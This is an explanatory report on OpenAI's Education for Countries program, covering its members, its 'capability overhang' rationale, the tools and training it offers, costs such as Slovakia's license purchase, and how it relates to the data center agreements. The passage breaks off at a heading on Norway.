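# OpenAI's Education for Countries program

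## What did OpenAI announce in January 2026?

OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, launched Education for Countries on 21 January 2026, during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. The program brings OpenAI's AI tools, training and research into national school and university systems. It started with eight members, made up of seven countries and an association of Italian universities. It is part of OpenAI for Countries, a larger scheme under which the company has made agreements with governments since May 2025 on data centers, AI adoption and worker training.

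On the same day, OpenAI announced that it would expand the whole scheme. It wanted governments to build more data centers and people in those countries to use AI more often and for harder work. In *Introducing OpenAI's Education for Countries*, OpenAI (2026) justified the new program by citing a "capability overhang", its name for the gap between what AI tools can do and how people use them. The company argued that schools and universities are among the main routes for closing that gap.

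### How OpenAI for Countries began

The scheme grew out of Stargate, the data center program that OpenAI announced in the United States in January 2025 with President Trump and two partners, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Data centers hold the computers that train and run AI models. Stargate's first large site was in Abilene, Texas. On 7 May 2025, OpenAI reported in *Introducing OpenAI for Countries* (OpenAI, 2025) that many governments had asked for their own Stargates, and it offered to help build them.

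The original offer was mostly about infrastructure. OpenAI would help a partner country build domestic data centers, provide its citizens with a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, and raise a national start-up fund with local investors. Partner countries would invest in the global Stargate project, and so, in OpenAI's words, in "continued US-led AI leadership". Education came up only as one of the public services that a localized ChatGPT might improve. OpenAI initially aimed for ten projects with individual countries or regions, and promised to coordinate them with the US government. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* notes that the government controls exports of the technology, which gives it a say in where OpenAI may deploy it.

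OpenAI gave the program the political purpose of spreading "democratic AI", by which it meant AI developed and used in line with long-standing democratic principles. In its view, people should be free to choose how they work with AI, governments should not use it to amass control, and companies should compete in a free market. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Axios that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI, and that there was limited time to influence the choice.

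The phrase's practical meaning is less clear, and Axios noted plenty of disagreement about it in the United States and elsewhere. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presented the scheme's first partner, the United Arab Emirates. The country is a federation of hereditary monarchies, so "democratic" can hardly refer to the partner's form of government. It seems to refer more to where the technology comes from and the terms on which people use it. In a separate paper on security, OpenAI named three principles for the scheme: to extend "our technology leadership", to build an international coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI", and to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. OpenAI also had a commercial motive. Axios judged that expansion abroad would help decide whether OpenAI's enormous investments pay off.

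In December 2025 OpenAI put George Osborne, Britain's Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister) from 2010 to 2016, in charge of the scheme. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced the appointment on social media on 16 December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025). Lightcap said governments need help understanding how AI fits into their economic strategy and into services such as health care and education. Osborne works from London and was still leading the scheme in the autumn of 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land*, still described it as the arm that takes the Stargate model abroad, although several of its agreements by then involved no data center.

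### The pitch at Davos

Five weeks after the appointment, Osborne and Lehane were in Davos promoting the scheme to government officials. They asked governments to build more data centers and to encourage more use of AI in areas such as education, health and disaster preparation, according to a Reuters report that RTÉ also published as *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*. OpenAI was then worth about $500 billion and was exploring a public share offering that could value it at up to $1 trillion, so more government partners would have been useful to it whatever the merits of its requests.

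Osborne (2026) warned in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, published on the day of the launch, that a small number of countries would pull further ahead while others risked falling behind in ways that would be hard to reverse. As a remedy, OpenAI offered several options from which each government could choose. Estonia was putting OpenAI's education product into its secondary schools, while in Norway and the United Arab Emirates OpenAI was working with other companies to build data centers and become the first customer of those centers.

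The expansion added six areas to the menu, and they were at very different stages. The fullest description is in OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), the report that the company released to accompany the announcement:

- Education: the new program for schools and universities.
- Health: work with ministries and health systems on helping people understand health information and on supporting the delivery of care.
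- Skills and certifications: courses and credentials in the use of AI that employers would recognize, beginning in parts of Europe, the Middle East and Africa and in Canada and Australia.
- Disaster response: help with forecasting, preparing for and recovering from natural disasters. OpenAI was exploring a flood and drought warning system with K-water, South Korea's national water authority.
- Cybersecurity: help for governments in protecting people and public services from scams, fraud and other online crime.
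- Start-up accelerators: national programs for founders of AI companies, with a related program for students.

Education was the only area for which OpenAI listed partners that had already joined. It described its work on disasters as exploratory, and for health it mentioned working with ministries but didn't name any. Osborne also said the creative and cultural sectors might be added later.

### Eight members and eleven countries

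At the launch, OpenAI named a "first cohort" of eight members: Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates and Italy's Conference of University Rectors (CRUI, from its Italian initials). CRUI is the national association of university heads, so its membership does not commit the Italian government or Italian schools to anything.

Reuters reported on the same day that eleven countries had signed up for OpenAI for Countries. That figure and the figure of eight education partners are both correct, because OpenAI counted the two groups separately. It listed eleven countries with "established partnerships" under the overall scheme and named the eight education partners in a note below that list. Four countries appear in both places.

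| Where OpenAI listed them in January 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Both lists | Estonia, Greece, Italy, United Arab Emirates |
| Only among the eleven national partnerships | Argentina, Australia, Germany, Ireland, Norway, South Korea, United Kingdom |
| Only in the education program | Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago |

Italy is on both lists through two separate arrangements. Its entry in the list of eleven covers start-ups and workforce readiness, including a partnership with a state-backed venture fund. Its education partner is the rectors' association. The two lists together cover fifteen countries.

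OpenAI did not explain why Jordan and Slovakia count as education partners but not among the eleven countries. The breadth of the agreements does not explain the difference well, since the company's entry for Estonia, one of the eleven, covers only schools. The number of countries in the scheme is also a poor guide to what each has agreed to do. In May 2025 OpenAI had set a target of ten infrastructure projects, but only six of the eleven entries describe new data centers or computing capacity: those for Argentina, Australia, Norway, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Ireland's entry describes workshops and training for small businesses and founders.

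For some members, the program was a new name for work already under way. OpenAI reported in January that its tools had reached more than 30,000 students, educators and researchers in Estonia in their first year there. Greece had already signed an agreement on secondary schools and start-ups, which OpenAI announced as "OpenAI for Greece". Kazakhstan's membership followed from a memorandum signed on 6 November 2025 during President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev's visit to the United States, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Joins First Global Cohort of OpenAI Edu Initiative*.

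### Two terms in the agreements

The program centers on ChatGPT Edu, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI supplies to universities and school systems. In practice, it differs from the ordinary chatbot because people get their accounts through an institution instead of signing up on their own. In Armenia, for example, which joined after the launch, a user logs in to a personal account on the school platform and clicks a button that opens the ChatGPT account provided to the school, according to PAN.am's *Armenian public schools gain access to ChatGPT Edu*.

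OpenAI and governments usually sign a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what they intend to do together that in most cases is not legally binding. Greece, Kazakhstan and Singapore all signed one. Chile's memorandum of 17 November 2026, which covers OpenAI for Countries but not the education program, is an unusually clear example. Its science ministry and OpenAI agreed to explore using AI in the ministry's paperwork, to train civil servants and to support start-ups. A joint team will set the goals later, and the parties have yet to settle what each will provide. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the memorandum "sets no investment or purchasing commitment". Other memoranda may have firmer terms, but a country can sign one with OpenAI without either side being obliged to spend or deliver anything.

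### Timeline to December 2026

- 21 January: OpenAI launches Education for Countries with eight members and promises to announce a further cohort "later in 2026".

- 20 May: At the Education World Forum, a conference in London, OpenAI reports on the first cohort's progress and welcomes Singapore to the program. OpenAI (2026), in *The next phase of OpenAI's Education for Countries*, also adds Codex, its software-writing agent, to the tools on offer. Singapore's digital ministry signs a wider memorandum with the company on the same day, which it announces in MDDI's *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026). The Astana Times had counted Singapore in the first cohort, but OpenAI's January list does not include it.

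- 29 May: Armenia's education minister signs a cooperation agreement in Yerevan with a co-founder of Firebird, a company that is investing in computing infrastructure in the country. OpenAI's representative takes part remotely, according to ARKA's *Large-Scale Collaboration*. In its education newsletter OpenAI presents the arrangement as part of Education for Countries and puts its reach at 50,000 students, teachers and researchers.

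- 18 September: PAN.am reports that Armenia's public schools have access to ChatGPT Edu from the 2026–27 school year.

- 10 November: OpenAI publishes *Responsible AI in Education*, a report on its work with governments in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and introduces it in OpenAI's *Closing the AI guidance gap in education*. The 21-page report draws on Estonia, Greece, Italy and Slovakia, among others. It contains no measured results on learning yet, according to PyTorchKR's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. OpenAI itself cautions in it that account activations, usage and satisfaction are not evidence that students learn more.

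- 5 December: Searches of the web and the news turn up no announcement naming the second cohort. Singapore and Armenia joined individually, and OpenAI has not described either as part of that cohort. When it welcomed Singapore in May, the company was still selecting countries for the next group and inviting others to apply.

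## What is the "capability overhang", and how strong is OpenAI's evidence for it?

The capability overhang is the premise of Education for Countries, and OpenAI argued for it in *Ending the Capability Overhang* in roughly five steps:

1. The biggest economic gains from a new technology come from everyday use more than from invention. OpenAI's examples run from steam engines to semiconductors.
2. AI's abilities are growing very fast.
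3. Most people's use of AI lags behind those abilities.
4. The lag is uneven. Some people and some countries use AI for much harder work than others do, and the difference may grow.
5. Governments can close the gap by helping people move from simple questions to complex work, and schools and universities are a critical route.

OpenAI offered history but no figures for the first step. Its companion paper for Europe, *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* (2026), cites a European Investment Bank study which found that AI was already raising labor productivity in Europe by about 4%. That is some evidence that adopting AI is beneficial, but it doesn't measure how much a country would gain if people who already use AI used it more deeply, and the rest of the argument depends on that gain.

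### How fast AI is improving

For the second step, OpenAI relied on METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete tasks, then estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. OpenAI reported that the best models could reliably do one-minute tasks in 2022 and tasks of more than 30 minutes by January 2026, with the length doubling about every seven months.

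The seven-month figure is now dated. According to METR (2026), it is based on models from 2019 to 2025 and an older set of tasks, which METR has since enlarged. The best models have started to outgrow the new set as well. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Any doubling time for the newest models is therefore uncertain, but the growth itself is hard to dispute. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis assuming more uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons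 could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

What this growth means for ordinary work is less clear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. OpenAI's example of progress, from one minute to 30, is therefore mostly across tasks of similar difficulty. METR's tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR expects time horizons to vary enormously across other kinds of work. OpenAI did cite a broader test, its own GDPval, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model could do about 70% of them as well as industry experts.

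Even in software and AI research, benchmarks may overstate what AI can do on the job. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated length was 33 times that in OpenAI's data and 41 times that in Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures from another index. But if the estimates are too high, part of the supposed gap between ability and use comes from overestimating AI's ability, and training users won't close that part.

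### The gaps OpenAI found

OpenAI measured depth of use by counting reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model produces while working through a problem before it answers. It calls these "thinking capabilities". Its main comparisons cover only ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month and have the same access to reasoning models. The "typical user" is the median subscriber, and the "power user" is at the 95th percentile of use.

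| Comparison | Difference in reasoning used |
|---|---|
| Power user and typical user | 7 times |
| The same, per message | Almost 3 times |
| Average OpenAI employee and typical user | 15 times |
| Leading and lagging countries, per user | 3 times |
| Highest and lowest EU country, per user | About 40% |

The country comparison covered more than 70 places with many ChatGPT users. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning, while Singapore and the Netherlands had the largest shares of their populations using ChatGPT. Osborne took this to mean that some countries were already using AI to solve harder problems, regardless of their resources.

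Differences between countries were largest for technical work. The average user in Singapore, the leading country for coding, sent more than three times as many coding messages as the average user in a typical country. For data analysis, software agents and other advanced tools, the leading countries were two to four times ahead. Searching for information and making images were much more evenly spread.

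Within Europe, countries with more users did not always have deeper use. Lithuania and Latvia had both. Greece, Italy and Poland had relatively few users, but their subscribers used a lot of reasoning. The Netherlands, Luxembourg and Malta had relatively many users, but their subscribers used less reasoning. So Greece and Italy, two countries in the education program's first cohort, were already doing well on the measure that OpenAI used to justify the program.

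### What the usage data can and cannot show

OpenAI compared heavy users with typical users, rather than comparing typical use with what the tools can do. It conceded in a footnote that this is an imperfect proxy, because heavy users don't mark the limit of the tools' capabilities. A large difference between the 95th percentile and the median is also unsurprising, and would probably appear in the use of spreadsheets or library cards too. The figures are a snapshot, so they can't support OpenAI's statement that the gap is widening.

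The country rankings probably reflect who subscribes in each country as much as how skilled the country is. A $20 subscription takes a much larger share of income in Pakistan than in the Netherlands, so the people who buy one in Pakistan are probably unusually committed users, a problem OpenAI acknowledged in its note on method. The European paper describes the same effect, with average depth of use tending to fall as more people adopt AI. Independent figures fit this explanation. OpenAI's data show deeper use in Italy than in Malta, but according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), only 20% of people in Italy had used generative AI in the previous three months, one of the lowest shares in the EU, compared with 47% in Malta, one of the highest.

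How regions rank also depends on the measure. In January, OpenAI put the EU's use of reasoning 17% above the rest of the world's. By October, Hale (2026) was reporting in *'The EU’s next chapter in AI is agentic'* on another OpenAI study in which Europe trailed other markets in the use of agents.

OpenAI used aggregated data with identifying details removed. Automated systems classified the content of messages, and no employee read individual users' data. This protects privacy and lets OpenAI study very large numbers of people in more detail than any survey could. But the data cover only ChatGPT, so a country where people prefer Google's or a Chinese company's models would appear to lag in OpenAI's figures. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* also points out this limitation. Counting tokens also treats more reasoning as better use, though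 a model may reason at length about a confused or trivial question as well as a hard and important one. The count doesn't measure whether the answer was right, saved any time or taught the user anything.

### Does deeper use make people more productive?

OpenAI's evidence on this comes from its earlier report, *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), for which it surveyed 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies. Users of ChatGPT's business version said it saved them 40 to 60 minutes on each day they used it. Those who reported saving more than ten hours a week used eight times as many credits, a measure of computing use, as those who reported saving none. People who used AI for about seven kinds of task reported saving five times as much time as people who used it for about four.

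These are workers' own estimates, and the link is a correlation. A programmer may use AI heavily and save a lot of time because programming suits AI, but a receptionist who used it just as heavily might not save as much. Osborne wrote that the differences in use "already translate into real productivity gains", and OpenAI's *AI for human agency* infers from power users' consumption that they can produce more valuable work, but neither conclusion follows from the survey.

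In January, OpenAI reported that 19% of monthly users of the business version had never tried data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. It left out the figures for daily users, which the earlier report puts at only 3%, 1% and 1%. Nearly all daily users have tried these tools, so most of the non-use is among people who open ChatGPT only occasionally. heise online notes that some of them may have jobs with no data to analyze.

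### Will 40% of skills change by 2030?

In the launch post, OpenAI gave a second reason for starting with schools. It wrote that, according to "studies", nearly 40% of the core skills workers rely on today will change by 2030, "driven largely by AI". The likely source is the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025*, in which employers expected 39% of workers' core skills to change by 2030.

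The figure is a forecast by managers, from a World Economic Forum survey of more than 1,000 large employers with over 14 million workers in 55 economies. The forecast had fallen from 44% in 2023, so employers came to expect less disruption during the first years of ChatGPT, perhaps because more of their staff had been trained. They expected technology to change skills more than any other trend would, and they ranked AI and big data as the fastest-growing skills. But technology here includes robots, cybersecurity and wider internet access, and the survey also covered the green transition, aging populations, trade conflict and economic uncertainty, so "driven largely by AI" is a stronger claim than the survey supports.

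The forecast also doesn't show that students need a chatbot. Employers most often called analytical thinking essential, followed by resilience and flexibility, and schools can teach these skills in other ways.

### Lack of skill, lack of need or caution?

The last step of the argument assumes that people stick to simple uses because they don't know how to do more. OpenAI's best defense of this assumption is its distinction between access to AI and "agency", meaning the ability and incentive to use it for real work. All Plus subscribers have the same tools, yet some use them far more than others, so access can't be the whole explanation. People may also say they don't need AI for more because they don't know what it can do. Someone who has only asked ChatGPT for recipes, for example, may be a poor judge of whether it could do their accounts.

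Evidence from businesses gives OpenAI's claim some support. Euronews (2026) reported that European firms most often cited a lack of expertise as their reason for not using AI, and that only about 2% of businesses said AI was not useful to them. Caution also played a part, with about 8% of businesses citing privacy and data protection and 7.5% citing unclear legal consequences.

Individuals give different reasons. In Eurostat's 2025 survey, 64% of people who had not used generative AI said the main reason was that they felt no need to. Another 14% didn't know how to use it, 9% didn't know it existed, and 7% were worried about privacy or security. ING's *AI monthly* found that "no need" was the most common answer in every eurozone country.

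However, asking for one main reason hides the others. Spain's statistics office, INE, evidently let people choose several, since its percentages add up to far more than 100. "Not necessary" still came first with 67%, but 44% were concerned about privacy, security or protection and 43% didn't know how to use the tools. Spain is an extreme case, because ING found that it had the eurozone's largest share of people who didn't know how. Still, its answers suggest that many people who see no need for the tools also lack the skill or have doubts about safety, so a government that offered only training would address one of three obstacles.

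These surveys asked people who don't use AI, while OpenAI's argument is mostly about people who use it lightly. The best evidence on light users is indirect and comes from OpenAI itself. *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that business users sent three times as many requests to large reasoning models in December 2026 as they had seven months earlier. Use was higher in technical fields, and it grew faster where the models had improved more on GDPval. People seem to be taking up advanced tools as the tools become useful for their particular work. Differences in need explain that pattern at least as well as differences in skill, and it fits poorly with OpenAI's warning in January that the overhang would not disappear on its own. Outside researchers can now examine such patterns more closely, because OpenAI released *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) with downloadable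 data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries.

The stronger argument for starting with schools is about inequality and quality of use, rather than raising the number of users. Young people are already the heaviest users of generative AI in Europe. Eurostat found that 64% of those aged 16 to 24 had used it, compared with 7% of those aged 65 to 74, so a government that only wanted to raise use would do better to start with older people. But use is unequal across education levels, at 49% among people with a high level of education and 22% among those with little or none, and a student who uses ChatGPT every day may still use it badly. A program meant to address these problems has to show that students use AI well and still learn the subject, which requires trials that measure learning rather than counts of tokens.

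## What does a country get when it joins, and what does it commit to?

Members of Education for Countries mainly get ChatGPT accounts for teachers and students, along with help in training people to use them and in studying the results. OpenAI's January announcement divided the offer into tools, research, training and a network of partners, but did not specify what members would pay or promise in return. The best evidence on that comes from governments and universities, especially in Slovakia, where the education ministry announced a price.

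### The tools

OpenAI advertises ChatGPT Edu as offering its latest models, security controls, compliance with EU data protection law and "cost-effective pricing". What an account includes depends on what the institution buys. *ChatGPT Education*, a user guide from the University of Tartu, Estonia's largest university, lists what staff get under the university's own one-year agreement with OpenAI. The basic license covers the GPT-5.2 Chat and GPT-4o models, web search, canvas, and custom GPTs, chatbots that a user sets up with instructions and documents for a particular job.

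At Tartu, reasoning models, deep research, voice, images, agents and Codex cost extra and are switched off unless someone orders them. The university charges for them in credits: 10 for a message to GPT-5.2's reasoning version, 30 for an agent's action and 50 for a deep research task. OpenAI based its case for the capability overhang largely on how little people use reasoning models and other advanced tools, but an institution that buys only the basic license gives people ChatGPT without most of those tools. Other members may have bought more.

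Canvas is a workspace for documents and code that opens beside the chat. A student can draft an essay there and ask ChatGPT to comment on one paragraph, instead of pasting the text back and forth.

### How study mode changes an answer

Ordinary ChatGPT tends to work as what Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* calls an "answer machine". OpenAI released study mode in July 2025 to make ChatGPT behave more like a tutor.

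Suppose a student asks ChatGPT to solve 3x + 7 = 22. Ordinary ChatGPT would probably subtract 7 from both sides, divide by 3 and answer x = 5. In study mode, it would be more likely to ask what the student would do first to get x alone. If the student suggested dividing by 3, it might point to the 7 and ask whether it would be easier to remove that first. Once the student reached 5, it might ask them to check the answer in the original equation and then try a similar one.

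According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), study mode ran on custom system instructions, which the model receives along with the student's question. OpenAI wrote them with teachers, scientists and experts in pedagogy. They direct the model to encourage active participation and curiosity, avoid overloading students, prompt them to reflect on their own thinking, and give useful feedback. OpenAI chose this method because it could revise the instructions quickly, and accepted that study mode would make mistakes and behave inconsistently between conversations. It planned to train the behavior into its main models later.

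Students can switch study mode off in the middle of a conversation, which is its obvious weakness. OpenAI calls this flexibility, but students who only want to finish their homework can still get the answer, so study mode mostly helps those who already want to learn the material. Furze (2025), in *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode*, also found that study mode saved details to ChatGPT's memory much more often than ordinary conversations did, which could confuse later answers for people who use the same account for other things.

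OpenAI built study mode for college students, although the program also reaches secondary schools. In August 2026, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a "learning-first experience," according to Langreo's *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures* (2026). In September, *Issue 5* (2026) of OpenAI's education newsletter announced that ChatGPT had added interactive quizzes. Countries don't need OpenAI for this style of teaching. Its rival Anthropic introduced a similar learning mode three months before study mode appeared, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's Study Mode will guide students to an answer stey by step*.

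### Research, training and partners

As part of the offer, OpenAI supports large studies by universities of how AI affects students' learning and teachers' productivity. The University of Tartu and Stanford University are studying 20,000 students in Estonia. The Slovak Ministry of Education says technical universities in Bratislava and Košice will examine how AI tools affect their own students' academic results. OpenAI also supplies a set of measurement methods, the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite.

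OpenAI has two training schemes that are easy to confuse. One of them, OpenAI Academy, offers free online courses to anyone with a ChatGPT account, so a country doesn't have to join the program to use them. OpenAI originally planned the Academy for developers and organizations, starting in low- and middle-income countries, but it now has courses for teachers and students too. The teachers' course, AI for Educators, takes 45 minutes and covers lesson planning, class activities, assessments and communications. Teachers earn a badge if they score at least 80% on a test of 10 to 20 questions, and those who fail can try again with a new selection of questions. OpenAI says these badges are not certifications.

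OpenAI Certifications are credentials that people can show to employers. OpenAI (2025) launched the first two courses in December 2025:

- AI Foundations teaches workers inside ChatGPT, which acts as the tutor, the place to practice and the source of feedback.
- ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers is for school teachers and opened on Coursera, an online course platform. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers* lists two OpenAI employees as instructors and more than 30,000 learners.

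Coursera's *Helping educators build AI confidence* says that the platform also provides the app for certification courses inside ChatGPT. ETS, an American testing organization, and Credly, which issues digital credentials, help OpenAI set standards. A full OpenAI Certification requires further courses and a practical project. A ministry should check which scheme it is getting, because the Academy also has a course called AI Foundations, which leads only to a badge.

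Much of this material is open to everyone, so the main benefit of membership is having it adapted to the country. OpenAI promises to work with ministries on training that fits national workforce priorities. In Singapore, for example, it supports teacher workshops and a local chapter of the Academy.

The network of partners is the vaguest part of the offer. OpenAI wants governments, researchers and education leaders to share what they learn and help shape responsible uses of AI. One visible result is a meeting in the United States of countries that work with OpenAI on education. The Slovak Ministry of Education reported in March 2026 that its minister, Tomáš Drucker, took part.

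### Who gets access first

OpenAI says countries usually start with teachers, who get the tools and training to lead the use of AI in class. University students can already use ChatGPT Edu. Secondary school students start with small pilots, which OpenAI develops with local leaders to make sure the tools are safe and fit the curriculum.

Slovakia has followed this order closely. It began with trainee teachers and their lecturers, and a few months later extended the offer to about 80,000 primary and secondary school teachers, according to *Drucker*, a report by the Slovak news agency TASR.

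Estonia moved much faster in its schools, where ChatGPT Edu was reaching more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers by May 2026. The University of Tartu, the country's largest, has been more cautious. It offers ChatGPT Edu mainly to employees and directs students without a paid license to Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which is free for them.

### How the offer changed in May

At the Education World Forum in May 2026, OpenAI reorganized the program around three "pillars".

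| January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Edu, GPT-5.2, study mode and canvas | ChatGPT, Codex and the API, adapted to local teaching |
| Research on learning outcomes | Research partnerships as the starting point for every deployment |
| Training and certifications for teachers and students | Training and certifications for teachers |
| Network of partners | No longer a separate part of the offer |

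The API (application programming interface) lets other software send requests to OpenAI's models. A ministry can use Codex to write software and the API to run it, so it can build its own tools instead of giving everyone the same chatbot. Singapore's education ministry and its government technology agency are developing more interactive ways for students to practice their mother tongues. In Estonia, more than 150 people joined a Codex hackathon, where about 30 teams worked on classroom tools such as a coach that gives feedback on math. The offer is therefore probably more useful to countries with good programmers.

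OpenAI's new emphasis on research is welcome. It wrote that deployments "begin as research partnerships", but this hasn't always happened in practice. Slovakia's agreement provided for research on AI's effects on teaching, but the ministry was already calling its pilot a success when it said the two universities would study student results later.

The description of the program also keeps changing. Nine days after the forum, OpenAI presented Armenia's membership as a package of tools, training, research and "builder pathways" (support for people turning ideas into products and companies). Selected participants there can expect Codex and API credits from OpenAI and computing capacity from its local partner, Firebird.

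In May, OpenAI announced a track for teachers called OpenAI Luminaries. It said the first phase would start "soon" and include designing tools and materials with teachers, producing practical classroom resources and sharing teachers' examples between countries. This could give teachers some influence over the products they are asked to use, but searches turn up no later account of how OpenAI chooses participants, whether it pays them or what they have produced.

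### Who signs, and does the agreement bind?

The signatories vary widely and often include private organizations. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis and several ministers signed Greece's memorandum, and OpenAI names the Onassis Foundation and Endeavor Greece, which supports entrepreneurs, as partners alongside the government. In Kazakhstan, two ministries signed with OpenAI, Kazakhtelecom (a telecommunications company) and Freedom Holding (a financial group), according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and OpenAI Signed a Memorandum to Develop Education through Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

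Memoranda usually aren't binding, but they can lead to firmer deals. Astana Hub, a Kazakh technology center, reports that a "main agreement" followed Kazakhstan's memorandum, with OpenAI and Freedom Holding among the signatories. Slovakia bought licenses. A country may therefore commit to very little when it joins the program, though it could commit to much more through later purchases.

Member countries can also use other companies' AI products. The Slovak Ministry of Education, for example, has also signed a memorandum with Google. In October 2026, the ministry let schools order paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the French company Mistral's chatbot for their teachers at no charge, according to Noviny.sk's *ChatGPT, Gemini či Copilot zadarmo?* (2026). The first of the four reached teachers in November. It was apparently Copilot, judging by Teraz.sk's *Učiteľom sa sprístupňuje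 prvý zo štyroch bezplatných nástrojov AI* (2026).

### Who pays?

Slovakia's ministry paid around €1.57 million for 20,000 ChatGPT Edu licenses, according to TASR's *Education Ministry Buys 20,000 ChatGPT-Edu Licences For Teachers* (15 January 2026). That is about €78.50 per person for a year, much less than the $240 an individual pays for a year of ChatGPT Plus. The comparison is rough because it is unclear from the ministry's announcement whether the price covers reasoning models and other features that cost extra at Tartu.

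In Slovakia, taxpayers fund the licenses that students and lecturers get for free. Other Slovak faculties can buy licenses on the same terms as the ministry, according to the Slovak Ministry of Education. Taxpayers may also be paying in other member countries that announce "free" access, including Armenia, where Armenpress' *Armenia launches partnership with OpenAI to introduce ChatGPT Edu* reported that the subscriptions would be free.

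The Slovak purchase covers one year. *Slovakia Invests in AI Education for Future Teachers* (Polakovičová) reports that the ministry plans to keep funding the licenses and to extend access to more universities and later to schools. If all 80,000 school teachers chose ChatGPT at the original price, the licenses would cost about €6.3 million a year. The actual bill will depend on how many teachers choose another company's tool and on any volume discount. EU money may cover part of it. In March 2026 the Slovak Ministry of Education drew up a project on AI in schools, *Podpora zodpovedného a pedagogicky zmysluplného využívania umelej inteligencie v regionálnom školstve*, for Program Slovensko, which distributes EU funds.

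At Tartu, anyone who orders a license must name a budget to pay for it. The university's agreement was due to end on 5 December 2026, and its IT department planned to consider renewal and alternatives before then. It advises staff to keep copies of important work elsewhere because material in ChatGPT Edu may not remain available.

Licenses are only part of the cost, because teachers also need time for training and schools need people to manage the tools. Greece's rules of May 2026 require trained teachers to supervise students' use of AI and every participating school to appoint an AI coordinator, according to PyTorchKR's summary of OpenAI's November report. In that report, OpenAI advises governments to consider the full cost when they buy AI, which is good advice but hard to follow without published prices. Searches turn up no full contract between OpenAI and a member, and no general rule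 on prices after a first agreement expires.

### What OpenAI receives

Besides any payment, OpenAI gets information that helps it develop its products. Osborne wrote that the company works with governments "to improve our models and education tools", and the January offer listed "future technology design" among the uses of the research. However, the Slovak ministry and the University of Tartu both say that OpenAI doesn't train its models on data from ChatGPT Edu, such as students' conversations.

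OpenAI sees at least the total usage of the tools. It reported that 44,000 active educators in Kazakhstan sent 1.5 million prompts in their first month, about 34 each. Figures like these also help it sell the program to other governments.

The terms of OpenAI's access to research data are much less clear. OpenAI has promised to publish the findings of the Estonian study, but it hasn't said in its announcements whether researchers give it individual students' records or only group results, or whether it can comment on a study before publication. In its November report, OpenAI recommends independent evaluations that the supplier cannot veto. A government could make this a condition of its contract.

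## How do the data centers and the health work relate to the education program?

OpenAI's original plan of May 2025 linked data centers to public services. Axios reported at the time that the new centers were to run localized versions of ChatGPT, with a particular focus on health care and education. By January 2026, data centers and public services had largely separated, with some governments having agreements about computing capacity and others having agreements to use OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *The next chapter for AI in the EU* (2026) lists infrastructure in Germany and Norway separately from education, start-ups and skills in Estonia, Greece, Ireland and Slovakia.

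### Which countries have which agreement

In an infrastructure agreement, a country hosts data centers and may help to fund them. In an adoption agreement, a government brings OpenAI's products, or training in how to use them, into schools, offices and other services. A country can adopt the products without hosting a data center, because people use ChatGPT over the internet. Estonia's schools, for example, have had ChatGPT Edu since September 2025 without an OpenAI data center in the country.

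The fifteen countries that OpenAI listed in January 2026 divide as follows.

| Agreement with OpenAI | Countries |
|---|---|
| Data centers or computing capacity, but not the education program | Argentina, Australia, Norway, South Korea, United Kingdom |
| Both | United Arab Emirates |
| Education program, but no data center | Estonia, Greece, Italy, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago |
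| Neither | Germany, Ireland |

A few countries are hard to classify. In its European paper, OpenAI calls its work in Germany a data center initiative, although its January list describes no new data center there. Britain's memorandum covers both AI adoption and infrastructure. Armenia's local partner, Firebird, is investing in computing infrastructure, which is different from hosting a data center for OpenAI. Malta has a different kind of adoption agreement. According to Constantin, it agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free ChatGPT Plus.

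### Norway: a first customer without a contract

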